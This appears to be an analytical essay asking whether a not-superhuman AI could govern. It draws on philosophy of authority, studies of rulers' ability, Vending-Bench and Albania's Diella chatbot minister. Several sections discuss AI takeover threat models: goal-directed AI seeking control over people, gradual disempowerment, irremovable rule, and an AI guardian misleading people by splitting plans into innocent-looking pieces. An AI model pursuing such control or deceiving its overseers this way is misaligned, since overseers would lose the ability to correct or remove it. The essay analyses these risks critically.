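# Can an AI That Is Not Superhuman Govern? Capability, Authority and Manipulability

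## What does it mean to say that an AI rules?

Much of the writing on whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems could govern concerns takeover, in which they seize power that nobody offered them. A government could also deliberately hand over power, one office at a time, to a system that nobody considers especially brilliant. In either case, "the AI is in charge" could mean that the AI is very good at something, that it gets its way, that people obey it, or that they ought to obey it. People arguing about AI and power often shift between these meanings.

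### The adviser and the king

Capability is how well a system performs a given kind of task, and can be high for one task and low for another. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including by getting others to act, whatever its source. Governing authority is a position whose decisions other people treat as binding, whether or not they ought to. Legitimacy is the moral right to hold such a position. A system can easily have one of these without another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress this about capability and power in their work on AI risk.

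Imagine a court with a brilliant adviser and a mediocre king. The adviser forecasts the harvest correctly every year and sees through every ambassador, but nobody does what she recommends. The king is slow and poorly informed, but people pay the taxes he announces. He has all the authority even though she is far more capable. If he poisoned the rightful heir to get the crown, he also lacks legitimacy, but he still has authority because people obey him.

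Real monarchies have come close to this. Walter Bagehot, the Victorian journalist, expected a constitutional monarch to be "a man of but common ability", and probably worse, given how royal families educate their children. In *The English Constitution*, he complained that George III "always preferred mediocrity" and that his dislikes damaged one ministry after another for more than forty years. Near the end of his career, the king refused to let Pitt form a coalition with Fox. Bagehot was arguing for cabinet government and was not a neutral judge of kings, but even on a kinder view of George III, abler men needed his consent. Bagehot also describes a case of power without office. After Queen Caroline died, the minister Sir Robert Walpole decided to ignore George II's daughters and rely on the king's mistress.

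In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes distinguished advisers from rulers by the reasons they give. A command comes with no reason beyond the will of the person who issues it, while counsel appeals to the listener's own benefit, so the listener is free to ignore it and bear the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) makes a related distinction. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, gives people a reason to believe something, while a practical authority gives them a reason to act. The entry takes its definition of obedience from the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff: doing what someone tells you to do because they tell you to do it. An AI whose economic forecasts every minister believed would be a theoretical authority, but it might not govern anything.

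Governing authority, as defined above, is close to what philosophers call de facto authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state has de facto authority when it keeps public order and people generally obey its rules because many of them think it has the right to make them. Not everyone has to believe this; it may be enough that state officials do. The ruler's ability is not part of this description, though it could well be one reason people accept a ruler.

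The word "legitimate" can also cause confusion because social scientists and philosophers tend to use it differently. Social scientists who follow Max Weber often apply it to any ruler whose subjects believe in the ruler's right to rule. Philosophers mostly ask whether that belief is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes a widely held view on which a body can be an effective authority without being legitimate. The philosophers' sense is the relevant one when asking whether an AI ought to rule, and an opinion poll showing that people accept an AI's rule would not settle that question.

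### Power to do things and power over people

Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) distinguishes power to do things from power over people. An agent has power to do things to the extent that it can carry out a broad range of actions, and both money and technology add to this power. It has power over a person to the extent that it can get that person to do what he or she otherwise would not do. Power over people can be harmless. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the training and assigns the positions with the team's consent and for the players' good. He calls illegitimate power over someone "domination".

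One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing any. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and the patients can also do more than before. Domination, by contrast, always has a victim. Bales uses this distinction to show that the following argument fails because it uses "power" in two senses: AI systems will acquire power; whenever one party gains power, another loses it; therefore humans will lose power. The first premise is about power-to, since it usually rests on the claim that things like money and computing help with almost any goal. The second premise is true of domination but not of power-to.

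The usual argument for the first premise applies to goal-directed systems. A system is goal-directed if, across many situations, it chooses actions because they bring about certain outcomes. A system that handles each case by a fixed procedure, without steering towards any outcome across cases, is not goal-directed, however well it performs.

Bales then looks for a better argument that AI power would lead to human loss. A goal-directed AI might seek control over people because their labour was useful to it, or because people left free could switch it off or build a rival. A weak system could not get control, and a very strong one would have little reason to seek it, since it could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from anyone. On this argument, AI systems would both want and get control over people only in a middle band of capability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks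 zone. Bales allows that this band may not exist, because any system strong enough to control people might already be too strong to have much reason to. Even inside the band, trade might secure human labour at less risk than force, as it sometimes does between nations.

An AI could also ruin people without governing them. If its goals covered very long periods and very large scales, it might take the resources that people live on without giving anyone an order. This would not require a Goldilocks zone. In a milder scenario of Bales's, humanity keeps most of the Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans would then have no say in most of what happened, but no AI would be telling them what to do. Neither case counts as ruling, which is power over people exercised through decisions that they treat as binding.

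### Four degrees of AI rule

Even in this narrower sense, rule is a matter of degree. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Magnus Vinding points out that "in power" can describe very different levels of power. An elected government is mostly in power in its country, and an AI with a similar share of power would be too. Total power would be bounded only by the limits of physics, and even the government of North Korea falls well short of that. Vinding separates how much power a ruler has from how the ruler exercises it, which can be democratic or totalitarian. Different AI systems might also hold power in different parts of the world, so AI rule need not mean that a single system controls everything.

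A second scale measures what people can still do about an AI's decisions. It has four degrees:

- Advice: the system recommends and a person decides. This is Hobbes's counsel.
- Reviewed decision: the system decides, and a human official can change or cancel the result in each case.
- Binding decision: what the system decides is final in the individual case, but people can still take the job away from it. Bagehot called a cabinet "a removable Government", whose tenure depends on its conduct, and an AI at this degree is removable in the same way.
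- Irremovable rule: nobody can take the job away any longer, either because the system would prevent it or because too much would stop working without it.

The degree can differ from one subject to another. A city might let an AI settle parking fines with no appeal but only advise on policing. Anyone who claims that an AI rules therefore has to say over what and to what degree. A title doesn't show either, so where Albania's AI minister falls on the scale depends on what officials can do with its decisions.

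The borders between the degrees are also weaker in practice than on paper. Hobbes noticed that counsel turns into command when someone makes a covenant to follow it. Both sides know about that change, but a less visible one happens when a reviewer can no longer review. According to Bagehot, George III used to read a certain class of documents before signing them, until Lord Thurlow told him that "it was nonsense his looking at them", because he could not understand them. The king went on signing. Similarly, an official who approves whatever a system produces, because they cannot check it, has in effect let a reviewed decision become a binding one without any change in the law.

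The step to irremovable rule could happen just as quietly. The LessWrong essay *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* summarises "gradual disempowerment", an idea that Jan Kulveit and colleagues put forward in 2025. On this view, people could lose control of their civilisation without being conquered by a superintelligence. They would hand over power bit by bit, as the economy and the state came to rely less on human participation. This is a possible path, and describing it is no evidence that anyone is far along it. But it does mean that the four degrees need not correspond to four levels of intelligence, since the same system could pass through all of them without becoming more intelligent.

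### Superhuman at what?

An AI is superhuman at a task if it is better than the best humans at it. For AI rule, the task is governing, so a non-superhuman AI is one that governs no better than capable human officials, even if it surpasses everyone at something else. A superintelligence, by contrast, greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A claim that an AI is superhuman should name the task, as mathematics in 2026 shows. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day,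 and counts it as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI since September. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, describes frontier AI systems as superhuman at one task, finding solutions to open mathematical problems.

Mathematics itself involves many different tasks. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, published in August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) judged that AI models were still not better than all humans at every aspect of the subject, because models that fast would otherwise have produced far more results. Gowers expected this remark to become outdated quickly, and it did when the AI company OpenAI released hundreds of results at once in October. But even the Riemann proof was joint work. According to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach, and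 Claude then supplied key steps that Alpöge admits to not yet fully understanding.

Observers disagree about how far this ability carries over to other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Elon Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate* (2026) reported that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that AI still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most teenagers learn to do with about 20 hours of practice. LeCun's example counts against superintelligence in the strict sense, but it has little bearing on whether an AI could govern, because governing does not require driving.

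The most worried reading comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test". Mathematics fits that description unusually well. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every logical step and rejects any that does not follow, so a model can make thousands of bad attempts without affecting the result. No program can check a pension reform this way, since its effects may take decades to appear and people will disagree about whether they are good. Hobbes drew much the same contrast when discussing who gives the best counsel. He held that where infallible rules exist, as in geometry, knowing the rule is worth more than any amount of experience, and that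 where they do not, the most experienced person judges best.

So the theorems show neither that AI can govern nor that it can't. Yudkowsky's worry also includes an indirect route. Developers can test how well a system makes better AI, and systems that do this well might produce successors that are good at many other things.

### Three claims about intelligence and rule

The claim that ruling requires superhuman intelligence seems odd when applied to rulers in general, since human beings have always governed one another without it. But George III does not refute the claim for AI, because he inherited a throne that people already obeyed, while an AI would have to acquire its authority, perhaps against resistance. Superhuman intelligence might be needed to win power but not to exercise it, or needed only to become impossible to remove.

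The second claim is that superhuman intelligence is enough for ruling. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets out a version of this claim as part of the standard argument for catastrophic risk: goal-directed superhuman AI systems with bad goals, on the scale likely to occur, could take control of the future from humans. "Superhuman" has to mean something broader there than skill at administration. The argument may also depend on premises about things other than intelligence. Bales lists greater capability as one reason why AI systems might be well placed to gain power, but the other two reasons are not forms of intelligence: the systems would outnumber people, and people would voluntarily hand them a great deal of power.

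The third claim is that a capable ruler cannot be manipulated. Manipulation means steering a decision-maker toward one's own ends through what it is told, shown or trained on, rather than through open argument or lawful instruction. Hobbes thought sovereigns were especially exposed to it because they learn about the country from counsellors, who often have interests of their own, while ordinary people learn from things they perceive directly, which have none. He warned that obscure language and appeals to passion serve only to deceive the listener or to lead him "towards other ends than his own". An AI in office would also depend on reports, and before that on its training data, and people with interests of their own can write both.

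## Does governing require more than human intelligence?

Humans have always governed one another, but governing could still require exceptional human ability. An AI would then have to match that ability before it could govern.

### The test scores of mayors

Sweden has unusually good evidence on how able its politicians are compared with other people, because its army tested about 90 percent of the men born there between 1951 and 1980. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched the scores to the records of everyone who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010. The men took the test at 18 or 19 and had reason to try hard, since better results led to more rewarding placements. The test covered problem solving and verbal, numerical and spatial ability. Psychologists then interviewed every man whose cognitive score was at least 5 on a scale of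 1 to 9, and graded him for leadership on traits such as emotional stability and the ability to carry out plans.

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman converted the cognitive scores into standard deviations above the average man. If the scores follow a bell curve, those deviations correspond to the following percentiles.

| Occupation (men, 2011) | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Percentile | Leadership score |
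|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 73rd | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 76th | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 80th | 6.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 84th | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 88th | 6.5 |

More than a quarter of Swedish men would outscore the average mayor. Swedish mayors have substantial responsibilities, since municipalities run the schools, child care and care for the elderly, spend about 25 percent of the country's GDP and employ 20 percent of its workers. The mayors' average score is slightly higher over six elections than in 2011 alone, at 0.68 standard deviations above the mean, or about the 75th percentile. The data leave out women, who held about a quarter of the mayoralties, and come from one rich and stable democracy.

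Swedish politics selects for ability. Average scores rise at each step from failed candidate to councillor to mayor to member of parliament, and politicians also outscore their brothers. But those selected are typically far from brilliant, and selection seems to favour leadership at least as much as cognitive ability. Economists score much higher than mayors on the cognitive test but clearly lower on the leadership grade.

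Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a country or a company, leaders should come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean. They admit that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives than they now hire, but find this implausible given how much companies pay them. That answer works less well for mayors, who earn about a third of what the head of a large company does. Perhaps very clever people would make better mayors but prefer to be doctors. The scores show how much ability is enough to hold the office and keep a town running, which is a lower standard than governing as well as possible.

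### Opinion and officials

David Hume's 1741 essay "Of the First Principles of Government" explains why holding office takes so little ability. Hume asked how a few people can easily govern a great many, although the many are always stronger, and concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. This opinion is partly opinion of interest, the belief that the present government does people good, or at least as much good as any other they could easily get. It is also partly opinion of right, the belief that certain people are entitled to power and that owners are entitled to their property. Hume added that even a tyrant who drives his subjects like animals has to lead his own guards by their opinions, so every ruler depends on some supporters.

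The governed hold these opinions. A taxpayer who thinks that the government is entitled to the money, and that everyone else will pay, has reason to pay however intelligent the finance minister is. A ruler can destroy such opinions by acting stupidly, but does not need to be clever to benefit from them.

Officials also do most of the work of governing. A reader commenting on *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that policymakers need thousands of bureaucrats to carry out their policies and keep them informed. The reader suspects that this dependence also stops some horrible ideas from becoming policy. The essayist doubts that big bureaucracies restrain leaders, and notes that start-ups tend to behave worse as they grow.

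This matters for AI because "governing" could mean replacing a minister or replacing the whole ministry, which is a much larger job. An AI that replaced only the minister could rely on the ministry's knowledge and habits, much as George III had a throne that people already obeyed. The Swedish scores are a fair guide to how able that AI would need to be. An AI that replaced the whole ministry would also have to supply everything its staff now provide, which mayors' test scores don't measure.

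### Do abler rulers get better results?

Even if an ordinary person can hold an office, a more capable one might do much more good in it. The effect of ability is hard to measure, since capable rulers may come to power in countries that are already doing well, and historians may call a king clever because his reign was a success.

*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) avoids both problems by studying the marriages of European royalty. Kings mostly inherited their thrones regardless of ability, and centuries of marriage between relatives had left some far more inbred than others. Royal families did not know that inbreeding tends to lower intelligence. To some extent, then, chance decided how able a monarch each state got.

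Carlos II of Spain is an extreme case. His parents were uncle and niece, and so many of their ancestors had also married relatives that he was slightly more inbred than a child of siblings would normally be. He began to talk at four and to walk at eight, and Spain declined badly during his reign. Carlos III, who came to the throne in 1759, was much less inbred, and historians regard him as one of the most successful rulers of his generation.

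The data cover 339 reigns in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. In the early twentieth century, the American biologist Frederick Adams Woods graded the monarchs' intelligence and the condition of their states. Ottinger and Voigtländer estimated how much inbreeding lowered a monarch's grade, then used only that part of the variation in ability to predict how the state did. Woods believed that marriages within successful dynasties produced better rulers, so his bias should have hidden the effect. To avoid relying on his judgement of the states, Ottinger and Voigtländer also measured changes in territory and urban population.

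An increase of one standard deviation in a monarch's ability improved the state's overall performance by 0.8 standard deviations, and added 16 percent to its territory and 14 percent to its urban population during the reign. Abler monarchs fought fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles. The results held when the researchers counted only the inbreeding that came from marriages before the parents' own. This check addresses the concern that royal parents might have married relatives because their state was already in trouble, which would make inbreeding a sign of decline and not a cause.

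These effects are large, but they are better evidence about bad rulers than about brilliant ones. The harm from inbreeding came mainly from the most inbred 30 percent of monarchs, and the data don't show what a ruler far above the normal human range would have added.

The effect also depended on how much power the monarch had. Where parliaments or other bodies substantially limited the ruler, an abler ruler brought no measurable gain in territory or urban population. Before 1600, a ruler's ability mattered about as much in England as in France and Spain, but after that it had no detectable effect in England. The test behind this comparison is weaker than the main one, because inbreeding predicts ability less reliably once the rulers are split into groups. However, comparing inbreeding directly with results shows the same pattern. George III ruled under such limits, but Bagehot could still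 be right that he damaged ministries, because that damage would not show up in figures for territory and urban population.

If something similar holds for AI, a mediocre system would do limited damage in an office with strong checks but could do a lot in one with few. So how capable a ruler needs to be depends partly on how much power the ruler has.

The evidence on modern leaders is more mixed. *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) covers more than 1,000 political leaders between 1875 and 2004. It uses cases where a leader left office through natural death or terminal illness, since the timing of these exits has little to do with the state of the economy. According to a passage from the paper quoted in the blog post *Do educated leaders matter?* (2011), growth fell by 0.713 percentage points after the loss of a leader with a postgraduate degree and by 0.05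 points after the loss of one without.

In "What Good Is a College Degree?" (2016), the political scientists Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu compared politicians with and without college degrees, using data on national leaders, members of the US Congress and Brazilian mayors. The graduates did not govern more prosperous countries, pass more bills or do better in elections, and they were no less likely to be corrupt.

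The two sides drew the line at different levels of education, so each could be right about its own comparison. Education is also an imperfect measure of ability. Among Swedish men, Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.51 between years of schooling and the cognitive score, and 0.30 between schooling and the leadership grade. Ottinger and Voigtländer also point out that in this kind of study, the choice of successor is not random, even if the timing of a leader's death is.

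Even large differences between leaders would be hard to see from outside. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much individual national leaders added to growth and found a statistically significant contribution for only a few. They also found that average growth during a leader's time in office was a largely useless measure of that contribution. Voters may not be much better at identifying good leaders. Bastos and Sánchez (2025), in *The Effects of Educated Leaders on Policy and Politics*, found that highly educated leaders in Brazil were no more likely to win re-election. So if an AI did govern better than any human, it might take decades of economic data to show it, and the noise in that data could also hide poor governing by an AI.

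### Does the task itself set a minimum?

Studies of human rulers cannot rule out the possibility that running a modern country well takes more than human ability. If it does, every human government falls short, and people put up with the results.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, stated a minimum of this kind in 1956. He called it the law of requisite variety. A regulator faces some number of possible situations and has some number of possible responses, and the outcome depends on both. According to the law, the number of different outcomes cannot be smaller than the number of situations divided by the number of responses:

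$$\text{outcomes} \geq \frac{\text{situations}}{\text{responses}}$$

Suppose a government could face 1,024 different situations and has 32 responses. Each response must cover 32 situations on average, so at least one must cover 32 or more. If the same response always leads to different outcomes in different situations, that response alone produces at least 32 different outcomes. A government that wanted a single outcome, such as a stable food supply at a stable price, could not get it every time, however cleverly it chose among its responses.

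Now suppose that the government has ten offices, each with only two responses, such as opening or closing a reservoir. Together they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint responses, enough to reduce the minimum number of outcomes to one.

The example depends on several assumptions:

- The same response must give a different outcome in each situation. This is often false in practice. Unemployment benefit helps people who lost their jobs for thousands of different reasons, so a single rule can deal with a lot of variety.
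- The government has to know which situation it is in before it responds.
- The right joint response has to exist for each situation, and the offices have to find it. If the situation consists of ten separate yes-or-no problems, each office can watch its own problem and ignore the rest. If the problems interact, for example because closing a port only makes sense when the railway is running, the offices have to share information and somebody has to settle conflicts.
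- All outcomes other than the desired one count as failures. Real governments can live with many different outcomes, and the law does not say how bad any of them is.

Ashby's law sets a minimum for the government as a whole, so no single mind inside it has to meet that minimum. This makes it more plausible that non-superhuman AI could govern, because developers can run many copies of an AI system and give each one a small job. But meeting the minimum is necessary for good control and doesn't guarantee it. A thousand mediocre offices could meet it together and still not find the right combination of responses.

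A government of many parts also needs the parts to be reliable. *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* uses "superhuman" to describe this kind of reliability, as in an organisation with, say, a 99.99 percent chance of not being corrupt. The essay gives the example of a team of 20 people who never take a bribe or intentionally deceive anyone, and considers that level of reliability impractical with human oversight alone. The arithmetic supports this, since if the 20 people fail independently, each has to be about 99.9995 percent reliable for the team to reach 99.99 percent. The essay proposes AI systems that advise and monitor human leaders, and explicitly does not propose replacing those leaders soon. AI systems might reach such figures without being more intelligent than the people they monitor. However, copies of one model don't fail independently, because a kind of lie that fools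 one copy probably fools all of them.

### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

Friedrich Hayek raised a different difficulty in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), which argued against central economic planning. He wrote that the knowledge a planner would need exists only in pieces scattered among millions of people, who know which machine is idle this week or which supplier is about to run late. Much of it goes out of date before anyone could report it. A market can use this knowledge through prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, though most of them do not know why it became scarce.

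A more intelligent planner would not solve this problem, because reasoning cannot replace facts the planner never receives. Hayek's objection therefore applies to a superintelligence without access to those facts as much as to a committee of average economists.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig gave a partial reply in "AI's Use of Knowledge in Society" (2025). AI can record know-how that used to exist only in people's heads, and can process far more information in one place than any human organisation can. Both changes weaken the case for leaving decisions with the people on the spot, and could move control towards the centre. If a shop's software tracks the stock on every shelf, head office no longer has to ask the manager about it.

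Their reply seems right about knowledge that leaves a trace in data, but it is less convincing about knowledge that people have reasons to hide. A factory manager who expects the centre to take away idle machines will not report them honestly, and a better computer does not change that incentive. In any case, the reply relies on data collection and processing capacity, so an AI with good access to records and the judgement of a decent civil servant might get most of the benefit. Governments that leave most prices to markets also need much less of this knowledge than Hayek's planners did.

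### The limits of looking ahead

Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence would not make for much better long-range strategy. If it did, a country with an ordinary ruler could lose out to one with a superhuman ruler. They divide work by how soon anyone can judge the result. Engineers can test a bridge design before building it, but nobody can confidently assess a ten-year strategy for a company or a country until somebody has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect AI to have a great advantage in work that can be judged early and little or none in strategy.

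Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict. Forecasting further ahead takes more skill and data, but some uncertainty remains however skilled the forecaster is. Heavy computation predicts the weather much better than rules of thumb do for days to weeks ahead. Beyond that, even the best model does little better than the seasonal average, which anyone can look up. If economies and politics behave the same way, a brilliant strategist's plan for twenty years from now will be about as good as a competent one's.

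They also expect long-range strategy to be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards. When the reward comes only after many steps, any of which might lead to a dead end, the system rarely gets a useful signal. With a 1 percent chance of a dead end at each step, about 37 percent of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 0.004 percent get through 1,000.

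Barak and Edelman contrast two ways of using AI at the top of a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and explains its recommendations in terms that people can check, such as selling at a loss now to gain market share. An AI chief executive follows a long strategy that has no short explanation, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen after searching an enormous number of possible moves. The strategy works only if the company sticks to it, so the board has to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would do this. They also see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, because real events would disrupt them. They therefore expect a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers to compete successfully with one run entirely by AI.

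One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only a single case in which deep strategy pays off, so the burden is on Barak and Edelman to show that there are none. Another thought that they had reversed the occupations, since mathematicians sometimes follow a plan for years before it leads to a proof, while many politicians look no further than the next election. Part of the essay is also out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote it when GPT-3 was a leading language model and reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. AI companies now routinely use reinforcement learning to train models that reason and act as agents, so the training difficulty was less of a barrier than it looked.

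I think... a better reply accepts everything they say about forecasting.

An AI chief executive that could forecast no further ahead than a human could still read every report, react within minutes and correct mistakes sooner. Small gains like these compound. If two companies start at the same size and one grows 1 percent faster each month, it will be about 3.3 times as large as the other after ten years, without forecasting more than a month ahead. Barak and Edelman could answer that a human chief executive with AI staff would get the same gains. They would be right as long as waiting for the human's approval did not slow the company down much, and the disagreement is largely about whether it would.

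Both positions suggest that governing does not require superhuman strategic judgement. If nobody can predict events much further ahead than anyone else, an AI with ordinary strategic judgement loses little by not being superhuman. If speed and attention to detail decide the outcome, an AI can have both without being a better strategist than a capable minister.

### Staying steady over time

Ashby's ten offices and Barak and Edelman's AI staff both rely on many limited systems working together, each of which must keep doing its job for a long time. In February 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a test in which an AI model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The model starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, orders stock by email and sets the prices. Each step is easy, but a run lasts months of simulated time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet,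 ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, while a person who tried the task once ended with about $840.

Some runs went much worse than the average suggests. Every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or got stuck in a pointless loop from which it rarely recovered. In one run, Claude tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures did not cluster around the time when the model's working memory filled up, so a lack of memory was probably not the cause.

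Those models are long out of date, and current ones can stay on a task for much longer. The result is still useful because it separates average performance from reliability. The model beat the human on average but was too inconsistent to run the machine unsupervised. For a government, the worst run may matter more than the average one, since a country cannot restart after a bad year. The simulation was also easier than real life, where customers tried to trick the AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic. It also didn't test whether the model could handle disagreement among citizens about what a government should do.

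### A guardian slightly above human level

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed having a limited AI watch over the whole world for 200 years while people worked out how to create much more powerful AI safely. This AI Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing dangerous technologies and helping to end disease and scarcity. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance. After 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

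Goertzel calls the Nanny mildly superhuman, by which he means that it might be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It is therefore not an example of rule by a non-superhuman AI. It is relevant because Goertzel thought a guardian with capped intelligence would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence.

He argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that advanced technology lets small groups do more and more damage, and that humans will become less and less able to monitor it. He thinks a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable, so a temporary guardian is probably the best option. He admits that the idea is "odious" and compares it to government, which he also dislikes but considers necessary.

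Goertzel answers several objections himself. He agrees that the Nanny would more or less require a world government, and says that either one party could impose it or the most powerful states could cooperate. He responds to the worry that the Nanny would become a dictator by arguing that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI built to keep its goals would have no reason to become greedy. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw after the Nanny is in charge.

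Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, brought the proposal to the forum LessWrong, where most commenters were sceptical. Vladimir Nesov thought the Nanny would be even harder to build than a fully friendly superintelligence, because it faces the same difficulties and also has to carry out one specific wish. Another commenter, MinibearRex, argued that anyone who could program such goals correctly would already have solved the hard part, stating human values.

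The most detailed criticism came from the commenter jimrandomh, who liked the cap on intelligence as a safeguard for a short test. Over a longer period, he thought, an AI with full control of the world would pose most of the same dangers with or without the cap. Its values could drift as the world changed and its old definitions stopped fitting. The rule about majority opposition would also be weak, because whether people object to an action depends heavily on how somebody presents it. The Nanny could split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces, or people could come to trust it so much that they objected to nothing. Its openness to human suggestions would be a security hole too, since it would have to tell good corrections from bad ones.

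Richard Kennaway doubted that the arrangement would be temporary. He noted that Britain's income tax has officially been temporary since 1842, but Parliament renews it every year.

Most of these criticisms do not depend on the Nanny being superhuman. A minister of average intelligence can present a plan misleadingly or find reasons to stay in office, and so could an AI of the same ability. Capping the Nanny's intelligence would therefore remove fewer of the dangers than Goertzel hoped. It might also sacrifice less than he feared, because so much of the Nanny's power would come from its equipment. Oscar Cunningham, another commenter, observed that anyone who controlled all those robots, factories and self-driving cars would need only mildly intelligent systems to do a lot of good.

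## What happened when AI systems were given public office?

Nobody has built anything like Goertzel's Nanny, but several institutions have given AI systems titles or seats that only people had held before. The case with the longest public record is Diella, a chatbot that Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made a minister in September 2025.

### From help desk to cabinet

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the portal Albanians use for hundreds of public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the portal and the state's other IT systems, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The first version answered typed questions and directed people to the right service. A later version spoke through an animated avatar in traditional dress, with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. By September 2025, Diella had handled about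 972,000 interactions, and about 36,000 documents carried its digital stamp. The portal's existing systems produced those documents, so the stamp does not mean that Diella had decided anything.

On September 11, Rama presented a new cabinet that included Diella. The Tirana Times (2025) reported that the chatbot would oversee all public procurement, the process by which a state buys goods and services. In a tender, companies bid for a public contract and officials choose the winner, so officials can take bribes in exchange for choosing a bidder. Rama said that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes the promise that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible, and every public fund 100% transparent."

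Rama argued that Diella would be honest, not that it would judge bids better than a good official. Nicole Anliker of the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* reports his remark that the chatbot has no cousins and so cannot favour them. He also called it his daughter and "very loyal to her father", though it is supposed to award the government's contracts impartially.

### Who answers for the minister?

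President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister by decree, and Article 3 of the decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella. On September 18, the government played a recorded video in parliament in which Diella's avatar said it had no personal ambitions or interests. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker ended the debate after 25 minutes. The governing Socialists then approved the cabinet.

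A year later, it was still unclear who was legally responsible for the minister's decisions. Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción*, a September 2026 report from the Spanish news agency EFE, says that the government never designated a specific person. This seems to contradict the decree, but both may be accurate, because a prime minister can be politically responsible for a project without being the official who signs the decisions that a losing bidder can challenge in court. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who must answer for Diella's decisions.

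Diella also has no staff, budget or building of its own. It has the title of minister but no ministry, so unlike an ordinary minister, it has no ministry officials to give orders to.

### What did Diella decide?

There is no good public evidence that Diella has decided a tender. After the appointment, the German broadcaster DW found that the avatar on the portal still greeted users with simple answers. In February 2026, the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu that nothing public showed that the system had begun making decisions on its own.

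In September 2026, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, according to EFE. The most direct evidence comes from Reida Kashta, who directs the Public Procurement Agency. She told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. In an undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister also said the goal was to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year.

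The news site Charter97 (2026) describes a December 2025 analysis in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations said Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with Kashta's account, in which Diella was not fully specified until nine months later. Perhaps the experts meant digital procurement more broadly, or accepted the government's description of Diella. Kashta is closer to the facts and had no obvious reason to understate the project's progress.

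### The agency under investigation

In December 2025, Albania's special court against corruption and organised crime put senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. The Tirana Times reported that eight people were under security measures, including the agency's director and deputy director. Prosecutors suspect those two of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders.

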